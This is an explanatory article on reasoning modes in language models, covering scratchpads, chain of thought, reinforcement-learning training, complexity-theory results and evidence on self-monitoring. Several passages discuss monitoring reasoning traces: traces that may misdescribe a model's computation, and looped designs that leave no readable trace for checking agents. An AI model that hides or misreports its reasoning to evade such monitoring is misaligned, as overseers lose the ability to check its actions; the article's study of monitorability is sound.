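# Reasoning modes in language models: scratchpad reasoning, planning before acting, and self-monitoring

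## What a reasoning mode is and how models came to have one

A reasoning mode is a setting in which a language model writes out reasoning before it gives its final answer. In an example from Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model first writes three lines of division (1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21), gives the result as 21, and then replies to the user. This preliminary text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to use such a mode well.

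Reasoning modes often improve results in mathematics, programming and other work with many steps. They resemble the way a person works through a hard problem on scratch paper, trying something, crossing it out and checking the answer at the end. People disagree about how far the resemblance goes, and this matters in practice because users may trust an answer more when they see working above it.

### One token at a time

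A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a single digit. To get the next token, software converts each token of the text so far into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, then transforms the result. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities. One run through the layers, which produces one token, is called a forward pass.

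The software then adds the new token to the end of the text, and the next forward pass takes the longer text as its input. The model therefore processes its own words in the same way as the user's question. If it has written "carry 1", every later pass can use the carry. The software also stores some numbers from earlier passes to avoid recomputing them, but in a standard model this only saves work, because a fresh run over the same text would give the same numbers.

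A language model usually has a fixed number of layers, so it uses the same layers to produce each token whether a question takes two steps or two hundred. Some newer models run each token through some of their layers more than once. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that anyone can download, runs its 22 layers twice, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a similar design, though Raschka found no official confirmation.

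### From scratchpads to rewards

In 2021, large language models could write simple programs but did badly at adding long numbers or predicting what a program would output. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed this partly to making the model answer in a single forward pass. They kept the same architecture but changed the task to include a scratchpad, a part of the output where the model writes intermediate results that it can read back. For 29 + 57, the training text showed 9 + 7 giving 6 with a carry of 1, then 2 + 5 plus the carry giving 8, and then the answer, 86.

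Researchers trained models of up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on sums of one to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned to add, while even the largest model without one failed. On sums of nine and ten digits, longer than any in training, models with a scratchpad improved steadily with size, but those without one failed completely.

The second task was to evaluate a polynomial, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, by writing down each term and then the total. Nye and colleagues tested a model of 137 billion parameters few-shot, with four worked examples in its prompt and no further training. They also fine-tuned a model of 8 billion parameters on the task.

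| Share of polynomials right | Answer at once | With a scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, 137 billion parameters | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Fine-tuned, 8 billion parameters | 31.8% | 50.7% |

The gains are large, but half of these small problems still came out wrong in the best case.

For the third task, the model had to predict the output of a Python program by writing out each line in the order it would run, followed by the value of every variable. On short artificial programs, the scratchpad raised fine-tuned models' accuracy from 20% to 41.5%. Programs written by people were harder. A model has to learn to use a scratchpad, and with few examples the format can lower accuracy. With only 374 training tasks, the model solved about 5% of the test tasks using a scratchpad and 10% when answering directly. The scratchpad did better only after the researchers added many more programs to the training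 set, and its best score was 26.6%.

The scratchpad models in these comparisons saw the intermediate steps during training, and that training alone might explain their better results. Nye and colleagues tested this on addition by taking models trained with a scratchpad and training them further to answer directly. The earlier scratchpad training brought no significant benefit, which suggests that at least much of the gain comes from writing out the steps while answering.

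For these early scratchpads, somebody had to design a notation for each task. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google wrote prompts that included a few problems with solutions worked out in ordinary sentences. Large models imitated the style on new problems and got more of them right. In the same year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that adding the words "Let's think step by step" was often enough, without any examples. The same prompt could now be used for arithmetic, logic puzzles and common-sense questions.

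A prompt, however, only draws out habits that a model has already picked up from its training text. At the end of their paper, Nye and colleagues had suggested getting past this limit by rewarding the model for correct answers, with a larger reward for a shorter scratchpad, and letting it learn for itself what to write. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dates the company's first convincing results with reasoning models to mid-2023. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and an account of how it had trained the model.

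The training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and a score shapes what it does next. In its simplest form the loop runs like this:

1. The developer takes a model that has already learned to predict a great deal of text, and collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a coding task with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts at one problem, each consisting of a trace and a final answer. The attempts differ because the choice of tokens is partly random.
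3. The program checks each final answer and gives the attempt a score, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
4. A learning algorithm compares each score with the average for that problem. It then adjusts the network's weights slightly, making the tokens of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse attempts less so.
5. The loop starts again with another problem, a very large number of times.

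Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average score is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. DeepSeek trained R1 with this kind of comparison and also scaled the differences by the spread of the scores.

Raschka describes the same loop for models that operate a computer. The model receives a task and a picture of the screen and predicts mouse movements and key presses. Software carries these out and returns a new picture. This repeats until the task succeeds or fails, and that outcome determines the score.

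In the basic version, the score depends only on the final answer. Training reinforces every token in a successful attempt equally, including any false step that didn't prevent a right answer. Habits such as rechecking a line can spread this way if attempts that contain them succeed more often. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has tried not to supervise the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide its reasoning. However, rewarding right answers doesn't directly encourage the model to report that reasoning accurately.

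### Reasoning modes in late 2026

Developers mostly steer these models by setting their reasoning effort, meaning how much a model writes before answering. OpenAI's developer guide lists seven levels, from "none" to "max", although each model offers only some of them. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* lists five, from "low" to "max". Developers can no longer switch off reasoning in several of the strongest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which reject requests for no reasoning.

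An effort level influences how much a model reasons but does not fix the length. In 2025, Anthropic still told developers in *Extended thinking* to set a maximum number of tokens for reasoning. Its newest models reject such a budget and determine for each request whether to write a trace and how long to make it. Anthropic warns that no level guarantees reasoning on a given request, and that a simple factual question may get a direct reply. OpenAI's models also adapt within each level, and OpenAI gives the usual range as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

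Models can now reason partway through a task as well as at the start. They often use tools by writing a request, such as for a web search or for a program to run, which the surrounding software carries out before returning the result. Models from both companies can reason between these calls, so a failed test or an unexpected search result can change what they do next. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the GPT-6 models can also continue reasoning while a slow tool is running.

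Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic shows users the raw reasoning trace. OpenAI provides a summary on request. Anthropic has a separate model write the summary, and its recent models return no reasoning text by default, though customers pay for every reasoning token. Pachocki says the trace in o1-preview was hidden mainly to protect it from pressure to look good, and secondarily to stop others from training their own models on it. Someone who opens the "thinking" panel in such a product is reading a summary of the trace, and the trace itself may not accurately record what the network did. Outside researchers who want full traces mostly use models with public weights, such as R1.

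### Monitoring and control

Developers describe reasoning modes using the vocabulary of human thought. Anthropic, for example, says Claude "checks intermediate results, and abandons paths that do not hold up". Psychologists have more exact terms for this. Nelson and Narens (1990) divided mental activity into two levels. The object level does the work, such as remembering a name or adding a column of figures. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* describes the scheme, the meta level contains a model of the object level, which tracks how the work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is the flow of instructions back.

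A student learning French vocabulary the night before a test is monitoring her learning when she tries to recall the word for "squirrel" and feels that she will have forgotten it by morning. She is exercising control when she responds by going over the word again, making up a rhyme for it, or moving on because she thinks it is unlikely to come up. Either can fail without the other. She may feel sure of a word she has wrong, or know that she has not learned the list and go to bed anyway. For a language model, monitoring would be judging how its own work is going, for example how likely an answer is to be right, and control would be acting on that judgement by continuing, checking, changing method, stopping or declining to answer.

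In psychology, metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) report in their survey *Metacognition in LLMs* that the word has no clear definition when researchers apply it to language models. Many use it for any procedure in which a model comments on its output and revises it, which fits the psychological meaning only loosely. Part of the difficulty is that a reasoning trace doesn't separate thinking from monitoring. The same network produces both a step in a division problem and the remark "let me check that", in one stream of text.

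A trace can contain three distinct activities. For 29 + 57, noting "6, carry 1" is writing an intermediate result. Deciding to add the units before the tens, or to compute 30 + 57 and subtract 1, is planning. Subtracting 57 from 86 to see whether the result is 29 is checking. The scratchpads of 2021 contained only intermediate results. The researchers had chosen the method, and the format included no step that would catch a wrong carry before it was used in the next line. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between proposing the next step and controlling the process, which means committing to a step, verifying it, branching, going back or abstaining. They argue that a long, fluent trace may propose steps without exercising any of this control.

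### Three accounts of the written reasoning

Researchers explain the benefit of writing out reasoning in three ways. Some say it adds computation, because each token brings another forward pass and leaves a result that later passes can use. Others say the reasoning trace lets a model monitor itself, notice mistakes and change course. The most sceptical researchers say training has shaped the trace because such text tends to precede rewarded answers, and they warn against reading it as thought, however reasonable it sounds.

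All three views can be partly true. A trace might supply real computation and still misdescribe it. But the views imply different answers to questions that experiments can address. Does changing a line of the trace change the answer? Can a model find its own error when no test or tool points to it, and does its confidence fall when it is wrong? Do answers keep getting more reliable as the model generates thousands more tokens? Does writing a plan first improve what the model then does?

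## The first account: writing adds computation

According to the first account, a reasoning mode helps because writing adds computation. The case is strongest for problems whose steps must happen in order, because a single forward pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps.

### The way back to the first layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which each layer takes its input from the layer below, at the same token and at earlier tokens. Results can therefore move up through the layers and forward through the text, but never down. If layer 60 of an 80-layer model computes a carry in an addition problem, layers 61 to 80 can use it at that token and all later ones, but the first 60 layers cannot.

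An intermediate result can return to the first layer only by being written as a token, which the next forward pass takes in at layer 1. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero.

Serial depth is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another. If the 80-layer model answers at once, its serial depth is 80 layers, however long the question is, because each layer processes all the question's tokens in parallel. Once it has written 1,000 tokens, a chain of dependent steps can run through about 80,000 layers. But each token, chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, carries at most about 17 bits back to the first layer, while the list of numbers at the top layer may have thousands of entries.

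### Five cards in a row

Composing permutations is a standard example of a task where writing out steps helps. Suppose five cards, A to E, are in a row. An instruction lists, for each place in the new row, the place in the old row its card comes from. So 2 3 4 5 1 moves the first card to the end and every other card one place to the left.

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
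| 2 1 3 4 5 | B A C D E |
| 2 3 4 5 1 | A C D E B |
| 1 2 5 4 3 | A C B E D |
| 4 1 2 3 5 | E A C B D |
| 5 4 3 2 1 | D B C A E |

Someone who writes down each row needs only the latest row and one instruction to get the next. Each step takes the same small amount of work, even the five-thousandth. The order of the instructions matters. Swapping the first two gives C B D E A after two steps instead of A C D E B. Adding up digits is easier for a transformer because their order doesn't matter and a layer can combine them all at once.

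A network could take a shortcut by merging instructions 1 and 2 into one while also merging 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on, then merging the results in pairs until one instruction remains. Eight instructions take three rounds, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty, so a deep network that had learned this method could handle quite long sequences without writing anything. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the sequence, so any fixed number of layers limits how long a sequence the network can handle this way.

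Some problems seem to have no shortcut. In iterated squaring, one squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus, and repeats. Starting from 3 with modulus 101, this gives 9, 81, 97, 16 and so on. Cryptographers conjecture that, for suitably chosen moduli, even a huge number of parallel processors can't compute the nth result much faster than by doing n squarings in a row.

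Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on both tasks. One group learned to write the intermediate results before the answer. Another received the same intermediate results as training targets but could not write them down and read them back. This comparison, like the earlier test by Nye and colleagues on addition, separates the effect of writing from that of the extra training information. On permutations, accuracy without written steps was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5, while models that wrote the steps solved the task well. On iterated squaring, a single-layer transformer was enough once it could write the steps. For sums modulo 7, which parallelise easily, shallow networks with only the extra training targets did well on sequences of moderate length.

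### Theorems about written steps

Complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the length of its input, n. It can describe exactly what a model with a fixed number of layers can and cannot compute.

Without written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers of gates can solve, however long the input. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote, and their number can grow as a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the usual proof, in which a small circuit of fixed depth reproduces each part of a transformer layer. Stacking a fixed number of these circuits still gives a fixed depth. The proof assumes that the number of bits used for each of the network's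 internal numbers grows only as log n.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how what a transformer can compute changes with the number of steps it writes.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Adding n digits modulo 7 |
| About log n | At most problems that need working memory proportional to log n | None known in which the steps help |
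| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve in one pass over the input, and some others | Composing n permutations of five cards |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time | Finding the output of a given logic circuit |

Formally, let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that some transformer solves by writing t(n) tokens before its answer. Let TIME and SPACE be the sets of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve within a given number of steps or amount of memory. Then

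TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

and, ignoring logarithmic factors,

CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²).

So a transformer that writes t(n) tokens can simulate at least t(n) steps of a Turing machine. The upper bounds imply, for instance, that a transformer that writes n tokens can't solve a problem that needs much more than n² steps or more than about n cells of memory.

The proof of the left-hand side shows how a trace can serve as memory. A Turing machine has a tape, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and an internal state. The transformer has no tape, so each token it writes records one step of the machine: the new state, the symbol written and the direction in which the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the network

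1. adds up all the recorded moves to get the head's current position,
2. finds the most recent step at which the head was in that position, and
3. reads off the symbol written then.

Attention, the operation by which a layer looks up earlier tokens, can do each of these.

Li and colleagues proved a similar result for circuits, showing that a transformer can reproduce any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, one per gate. Suppose a circuit computes "NOT x₁" and then "x₂ AND the previous result". For x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model writes 1 for the first gate, reads it back, and writes 1 for the second. The circuit can have any depth because each gate's result is fed back in at the bottom layer.

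They also explain why very short traces add so little. If each token is either 0 or 1, a trace of log₂ n tokens has only n possible forms. A wide, shallow circuit can try all n in parallel and keep the one that is consistent. A trace of n tokens has 2ⁿ possible forms, which is far too many to try this way.

These proofs use abstract notation, but ordinary mathematical writing works too. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations, using whole numbers modulo a prime. They proved that no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can answer these problems directly at every length. But a five-layer transformer can simplify an expression by writing out one operation at a time, and a four-layer one can solve the equations by writing out the elimination of variables.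 Answering directly fails because the work doesn't divide well into parts that can run at the same time, not because there is too much of it.

Some tasks require many written steps. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) studies repeatedly applying a function to its own output, such as finding a person's boss, then that boss's boss, and so on, in a company of n people. A single-layer transformer with H attention heads, d numbers per token and p bits per number needs at least on the order of √(n/(Hdp)) written steps to do this.

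### Being able to express a solution is not learning it

All of these theorems are about whether suitable weights exist, and training may never find them even if they do. Merrill and Sabharwal did not analyse learning, and Feng and colleagues left open how well models generalise from worked examples.

Small experiments give some reason for optimism. Feng and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on a million examples per task, covering arithmetic, equations and two standard problems from algorithms textbooks. Models that wrote out their steps were almost always right, even on systems of five equations whose solutions ran to about 500 tokens. Models of three to five layers that answered directly mostly scored below 60%. Training with written steps still gave accuracy above 95% when 30% of the training examples had a missing step and a wrong token. After training on expressions with up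 to 15 operations, the model still did well on 16 to 18. But the researchers supplied the right steps in training, whereas a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning has to discover useful ones, and the theorems don't guarantee that it will.

Some of the separations also rest on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of depth log n with two-input gates can solve, and composing permutations of five items is among the hardest of them. If fixed-depth circuits could do it at every length, the two classes would be the same. Most theorists think they differ, but Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August 2026 that nobody had even ruled out that TC⁰ equals P. A weaker result doesn't need the assumption. Li and colleagues showed that if the network's numbers have a fixed number of bits, it also loses the majority gates and can't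 compute whether a long string has an odd number of ones. Writing a number of steps proportional to the string's length is enough to fix this.

The theorems have two more practical limits. They cover inputs of every length, so a model that provably fails somewhere may fail only on inputs far longer than anyone uses. A polynomial number of steps can also be impractically large. For an input of 10,000 tokens, n² steps means 100 million tokens. The theorems establish that writing can add serial depth and that some problems need it, but they don't establish how much of a real model's trace serves this purpose.

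### Connecting facts that rarely appear together

Written steps can also help with questions that need little sequential computation. "What is the climate of France's capital?" takes two steps, well within the depth of any large model. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) offer a different explanation for such cases, based on the training data. A Wikipedia page about France names its capital, and a page about Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect France's capital to its climate directly. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can reach the answer through two connections that are common in its training data.

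The same idea works for probabilities. Suppose A makes B likely and B makes C likely, and that A affects C only through B. Then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) P(B | A),

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. Say B is true 90% of the time when A is, and C is true 90% of the time when B is true and 10% of the time when it is false. The right answer for C given A is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A learner that has seen A with B and B with C, but never A with C, has no direct evidence for this number and can still calculate it by going through B. Prystawski and colleagues proved, for a simplified learner trained on neighbouring pairs in a chain of variables, that going through the intermediate variables always gives a less biased estimate than guessing directly.

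They then tested this on small transformers. Each model trained on a million samples from an artificial set of 100 linked yes-or-no variables, with only a subset shown in each sample. The researchers kept certain strongly related pairs from ever appearing together, then asked the model to predict one variable from the other. Written steps improved these predictions when the training samples showed clusters of variables that influenced each other. They brought no substantial benefit when each sample showed nearly all the variables, or when the clusters were unrelated to which variables influenced each other. For pairs that had appeared together in training, direct answers were already almost perfect.

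In a control condition, the model first generated values for irrelevant variables. It ran just as many extra forward passes but predicted no better than before, so in this setting the gain came from the content of the steps rather than the extra computation. Still, the two explanations cover different cases. The card problem includes everything the model needs in the question, so a shortage of co-occurring facts can't explain why it is hard. A shortage of layers can't explain the question about Paris.

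### Which tasks gain

In 2024 Zayne Sprague and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Step-by-step prompting helped a lot in mathematics and symbolic logic, and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Much of the benefit came from doing calculations, and passing these to a program designed for symbolic problems worked better still. These results are roughly what one would expect if written steps mainly supply serial computation.

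Those models reasoned because a prompt asked them to, before developers commonly trained models to reason well. More recent evidence suggests that written reasoning now helps with a wider range of work. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff attribute most of the gains in capability since GPT-4 to it. They measured each model's time horizon, the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. Without written reasoning, the time horizon has doubled about every 373 days since 2019. The evaluator METR had earlier found a doubling every 182 days on software tasks where models could reason in writing. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the software agents could also run code and read the results, but it suggests that written reasoning helps with much more than mathematical problems.

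### What models do without writing

To get these figures, Ward and colleagues gave 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), questions from 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and other areas. They used prompts and restricted output formats to stop the models from writing any reasoning before answering. GPT-5.5 did best, with a horizon of about three minutes, meaning it was right half the time on questions that take a person with pencil, paper and calculator about that long.

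The researchers also measured difficulty by how much an older reasoning model, o3-mini, had to write. They ran it eight times on each question and counted the tokens in its shortest successful trace. GPT-5.5 could answer about half of the questions that took o3-mini 1,500 tokens. So the length of a trace is a poor guide to how many steps a problem requires, because a stronger model can do internally much of what a weaker one has to write out.

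Both measures have weaknesses. Another language model estimated the human times for some benchmarks, and some questions test memory more than reasoning. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is wide, from 167 to 691 days. The estimates may also be too low, because answering immediately may be unnatural for a model trained to reason first. If the trend continues, the horizon would reach about 25 minutes by 2030.

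Researchers have tested whether extra tokens help a model that can't write anything useful in them. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues had a model print only dots before its answer, and it did no better than when it answered at once. Newer models can benefit from the extra tokens. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats ...*, Greenblatt tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from school contests. In some runs, he put the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem, or repeated the problem several times, before the model had to answer.

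| What came before the answer | Problems right (Opus 4.5) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.2% |
| Counting from 1 to 300 | 51.0% |
| The problem stated five times | 51.2% |
| 12,000 tokens of reasoning | 90.6% |

The kind of filler made little difference. Rows of dots brought the score to 50%, and 300 words of dummy Latin brought it to 51%. On generated arithmetic problems, such as nested sums and products, counting to 100 raised accuracy from 46.8% to 58.7%. But GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 showed no clear benefit from filler. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler, although repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%.

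Filler tokens add computation, but because they are fixed in advance and processed in parallel, the model can't use them to feed a later layer's result back into layer 1. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that a fixed-depth transformer with a polynomial amount of such padding can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, so padding makes the computation wider but not deeper. Opus 4.5 may work on different parts of a sum at different filler positions, but Greenblatt did not examine the network's internals to check. He also could not tell whether filler helps with anything other than arithmetic. The model gained about 6 percentage points from 300 filler tokens and 45 from written reasoning, so most of the benefit requires tokens that the model can choose.

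### Recurrent depth: more layers without more text

A network can also gain serial depth without writing, by running each token through some of its layers more than once, as Nanbeige4.2-3B does. This design is called a looped transformer, or recurrent depth. If h is the network's internal state and F is the repeated block of layers, each loop computes

hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ)

with the same weights every time. Twelve layers applied twice give a depth of 24, but the model has to store only twelve layers' worth of weights. Unlike a token, the state that passes from one loop to the next is a full set of numbers, and nobody can read it as text.

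In theory, looping can solve problems that filler can't. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that, under standard assumptions, a padded transformer can solve problems beyond TC⁰ if the number of loops grows with log n. One such problem is composing permutations, which takes about log n rounds when they are merged in pairs. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), reasoning in internal states also uses parallel computation more efficiently than written steps, which have to come one at a time.

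In practice the gains are uneven, as Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) show in their survey *Looped Transformers*. In one comparison, applying twelve layers twice beat 24 separate layers on mathematical word problems, 34.3% to 29.3%, but was slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Applying four layers six times scored 4.5 points below the 24 separate layers. Extra loops also bring diminishing returns. A research model called Huginn scored 58.5% on a common-sense test with 8 loops, 64.7% with 16 and 65.2% with 32, and going from 16 to 32 loops nearly halved its speed.

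Reports that GPT-6 Astra uses this design drew wide attention in September 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, describes the concern that computation inside a loop leaves no reasoning trace for companies to read when they check whether agents are doing things they shouldn't. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki wrote that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

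If that is right, looping has changed little so far. Doubling the depth of each forward pass adds as much serial depth as doubling the number of written tokens, so the model could at most do the same serial work in a trace half as long. Without a trace, it would have only twice the depth of GPT-4, whereas a trace of 10,000 tokens multiplies the available depth by about 10,000. Pachocki expects traces to become harder to monitor, but for reasons that don't depend on the architecture.

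Several critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not. He called for an industry standard with precise technical limits.

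## The second account: the model monitors and corrects itself

Extra computation helps only if a model uses it well. A model could write 10,000 tokens while following an approach that failed at the second line. Supporters of the second account say reasoning models do better because training has taught them to monitor their progress and adjust. These models verify results, set subgoals, and change method when an approach fails.

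The argument for this account is based on the training reward. A model's first idea often fails on a hard problem, so in many of the attempts that training reinforces, the model will have noticed a mistake and recovered. Checking at random would help little, because it uses tokens and sometimes leads a model to abandon correct work. A model gets the most reward by checking when something is wrong, which requires monitoring and control in the psychologists' sense.

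### Reflection in DeepSeek's R1-Zero

The best-known evidence comes from R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained while developing R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company applied reinforcement learning to a base model, which had only learned to predict text, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The researchers suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right and whether the model had put its reasoning in the required place.

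Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew much longer. The researchers also counted uses of ten reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Partway through an equation with nested square roots, one intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the beginning.

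*SRPO* (2025), by another team, also reports that reflection and backtracking gradually became more frequent during training, and that the model sometimes wrote code to check a mathematical result.

Word counts are weak evidence of monitoring, though, because a model can write "wait" without reconsidering anything. DeepSeek's list also included "but" and "however", which are common in any argument. Longer responses have more room for such words, and at step 8,200, close to the spike in "wait", the team doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

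### The Countdown experiments

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, went beyond counting by changing how models behaved before reinforcement learning and observing what difference it made. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They looked for four behaviours:

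| Behaviour | What it might look like in this puzzle |
|---|---|
| Verification | "30 + 4 − 3 is 31, which is not 32" |
| Backtracking | Giving up on that sum and trying multiplication |
| Subgoal setting | "First make 8 from 25, 30 and 3" |
| Backward chaining | "32 is 8 × 4, so I need an 8" |

The researchers gave identical training to two base models of about the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both scored low at first. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became longer and more accurate, and by step 250 it solved about 60% of the puzzles, compared with 30% for Llama. Qwen had shown all four behaviours more often than Llama before training. A much larger Llama model showed more of them than the small one but still rarely backtracked. Gandhi and colleagues argue that Llama improved less because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs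 in some successful attempts, and Llama's attempts contained little of it.

To test this, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions that used only chosen behaviours. They fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of these solutions, a step they call priming, and then repeated the reinforcement learning.

| Examples Llama saw first | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder tokens | About 30–35% |
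| All four behaviours | As good as Qwen or better |
| All four behaviours, every answer wrong | The same as with right answers |

The placeholder examples were as long as the real ones, so more room to compute was not enough by itself. The wrong-answer examples are more striking, because Llama can't have learned correct solutions from them. It picked up a way of working instead, and the later rewards taught it to apply this successfully. When a model had seen all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and made the other two rarer.

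Priming used Countdown puzzles, so the result might have been specific to that game. Gandhi and colleagues therefore turned to OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, though the four behaviours were rare even there. They made two training sets of 8.3 million tokens from these pages, one rich in the behaviours and one with few of them, both rewritten in the same format. Llama trained on the rich set then improved about as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning, while Llama trained on the other set improved only a little.

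This is good causal evidence that a model's early habits affect how much it gains from reinforcement learning. But both models were small, and Countdown is played mostly by trying combinations and rejecting them. Gandhi and colleagues expect other behaviours to help on other tasks. Later in training, Qwen also stopped writing remarks such as "too high" and simply tried one combination after another until one worked. A model may therefore write out its self-evaluation only during an early stage of learning a task.

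### The dispute over sudden insight

Critics object that reinforcement learning didn't create these habits, because base models already write reflective phrases. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the phrases differ by model family. Qwen2.5 models often write "double-check", while Llama models more often write "think again". This probably reflects differences in their training text.

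Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. The word matters because it accounted for about 97% of the reflections that a keyword search found in R1's output, according to *From Emergence to Control* (2025). Kou and colleagues examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from base models that almost never used "wait". The word stayed almost absent in 17 of them, although accuracy on a set of competition problems rose by a median of 43 percentage points across all 18. By contrast, 13 of 14 such base models began using the word after fine-tuning on reasoning traces. In OLMo-3, whose developers released every stage of training, the word became about 100 times more frequent during a stage whose data included reasoning traces.

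The word "wait" isn't necessary either. Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write it often and then gave the model reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word disappeared completely.

A second objection is that changes of mind rarely help. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained small models with reinforcement learning and had GPT-4o label more than a million traces to find places where the model switched strategies.

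| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Right without a shift | Right with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, cryptic crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |

On the crosswords, by contrast, attempts that contained a shift did better, but that advantage was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared attempts at the same clue. They also found that full "aha moments" were extremely rare. They defined these as cases where a model that had consistently failed a problem, and had rarely shifted on it, started to do better on the attempts that contained a shift.

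Supporters of the second account have a reasonable answer to both objections. Gandhi and colleagues' explanation already assumes that useful habits exist before reinforcement learning, so finding them in base models barely weakens it. The finding does undermine the more dramatic claim that R1-Zero discovered reflection by itself.

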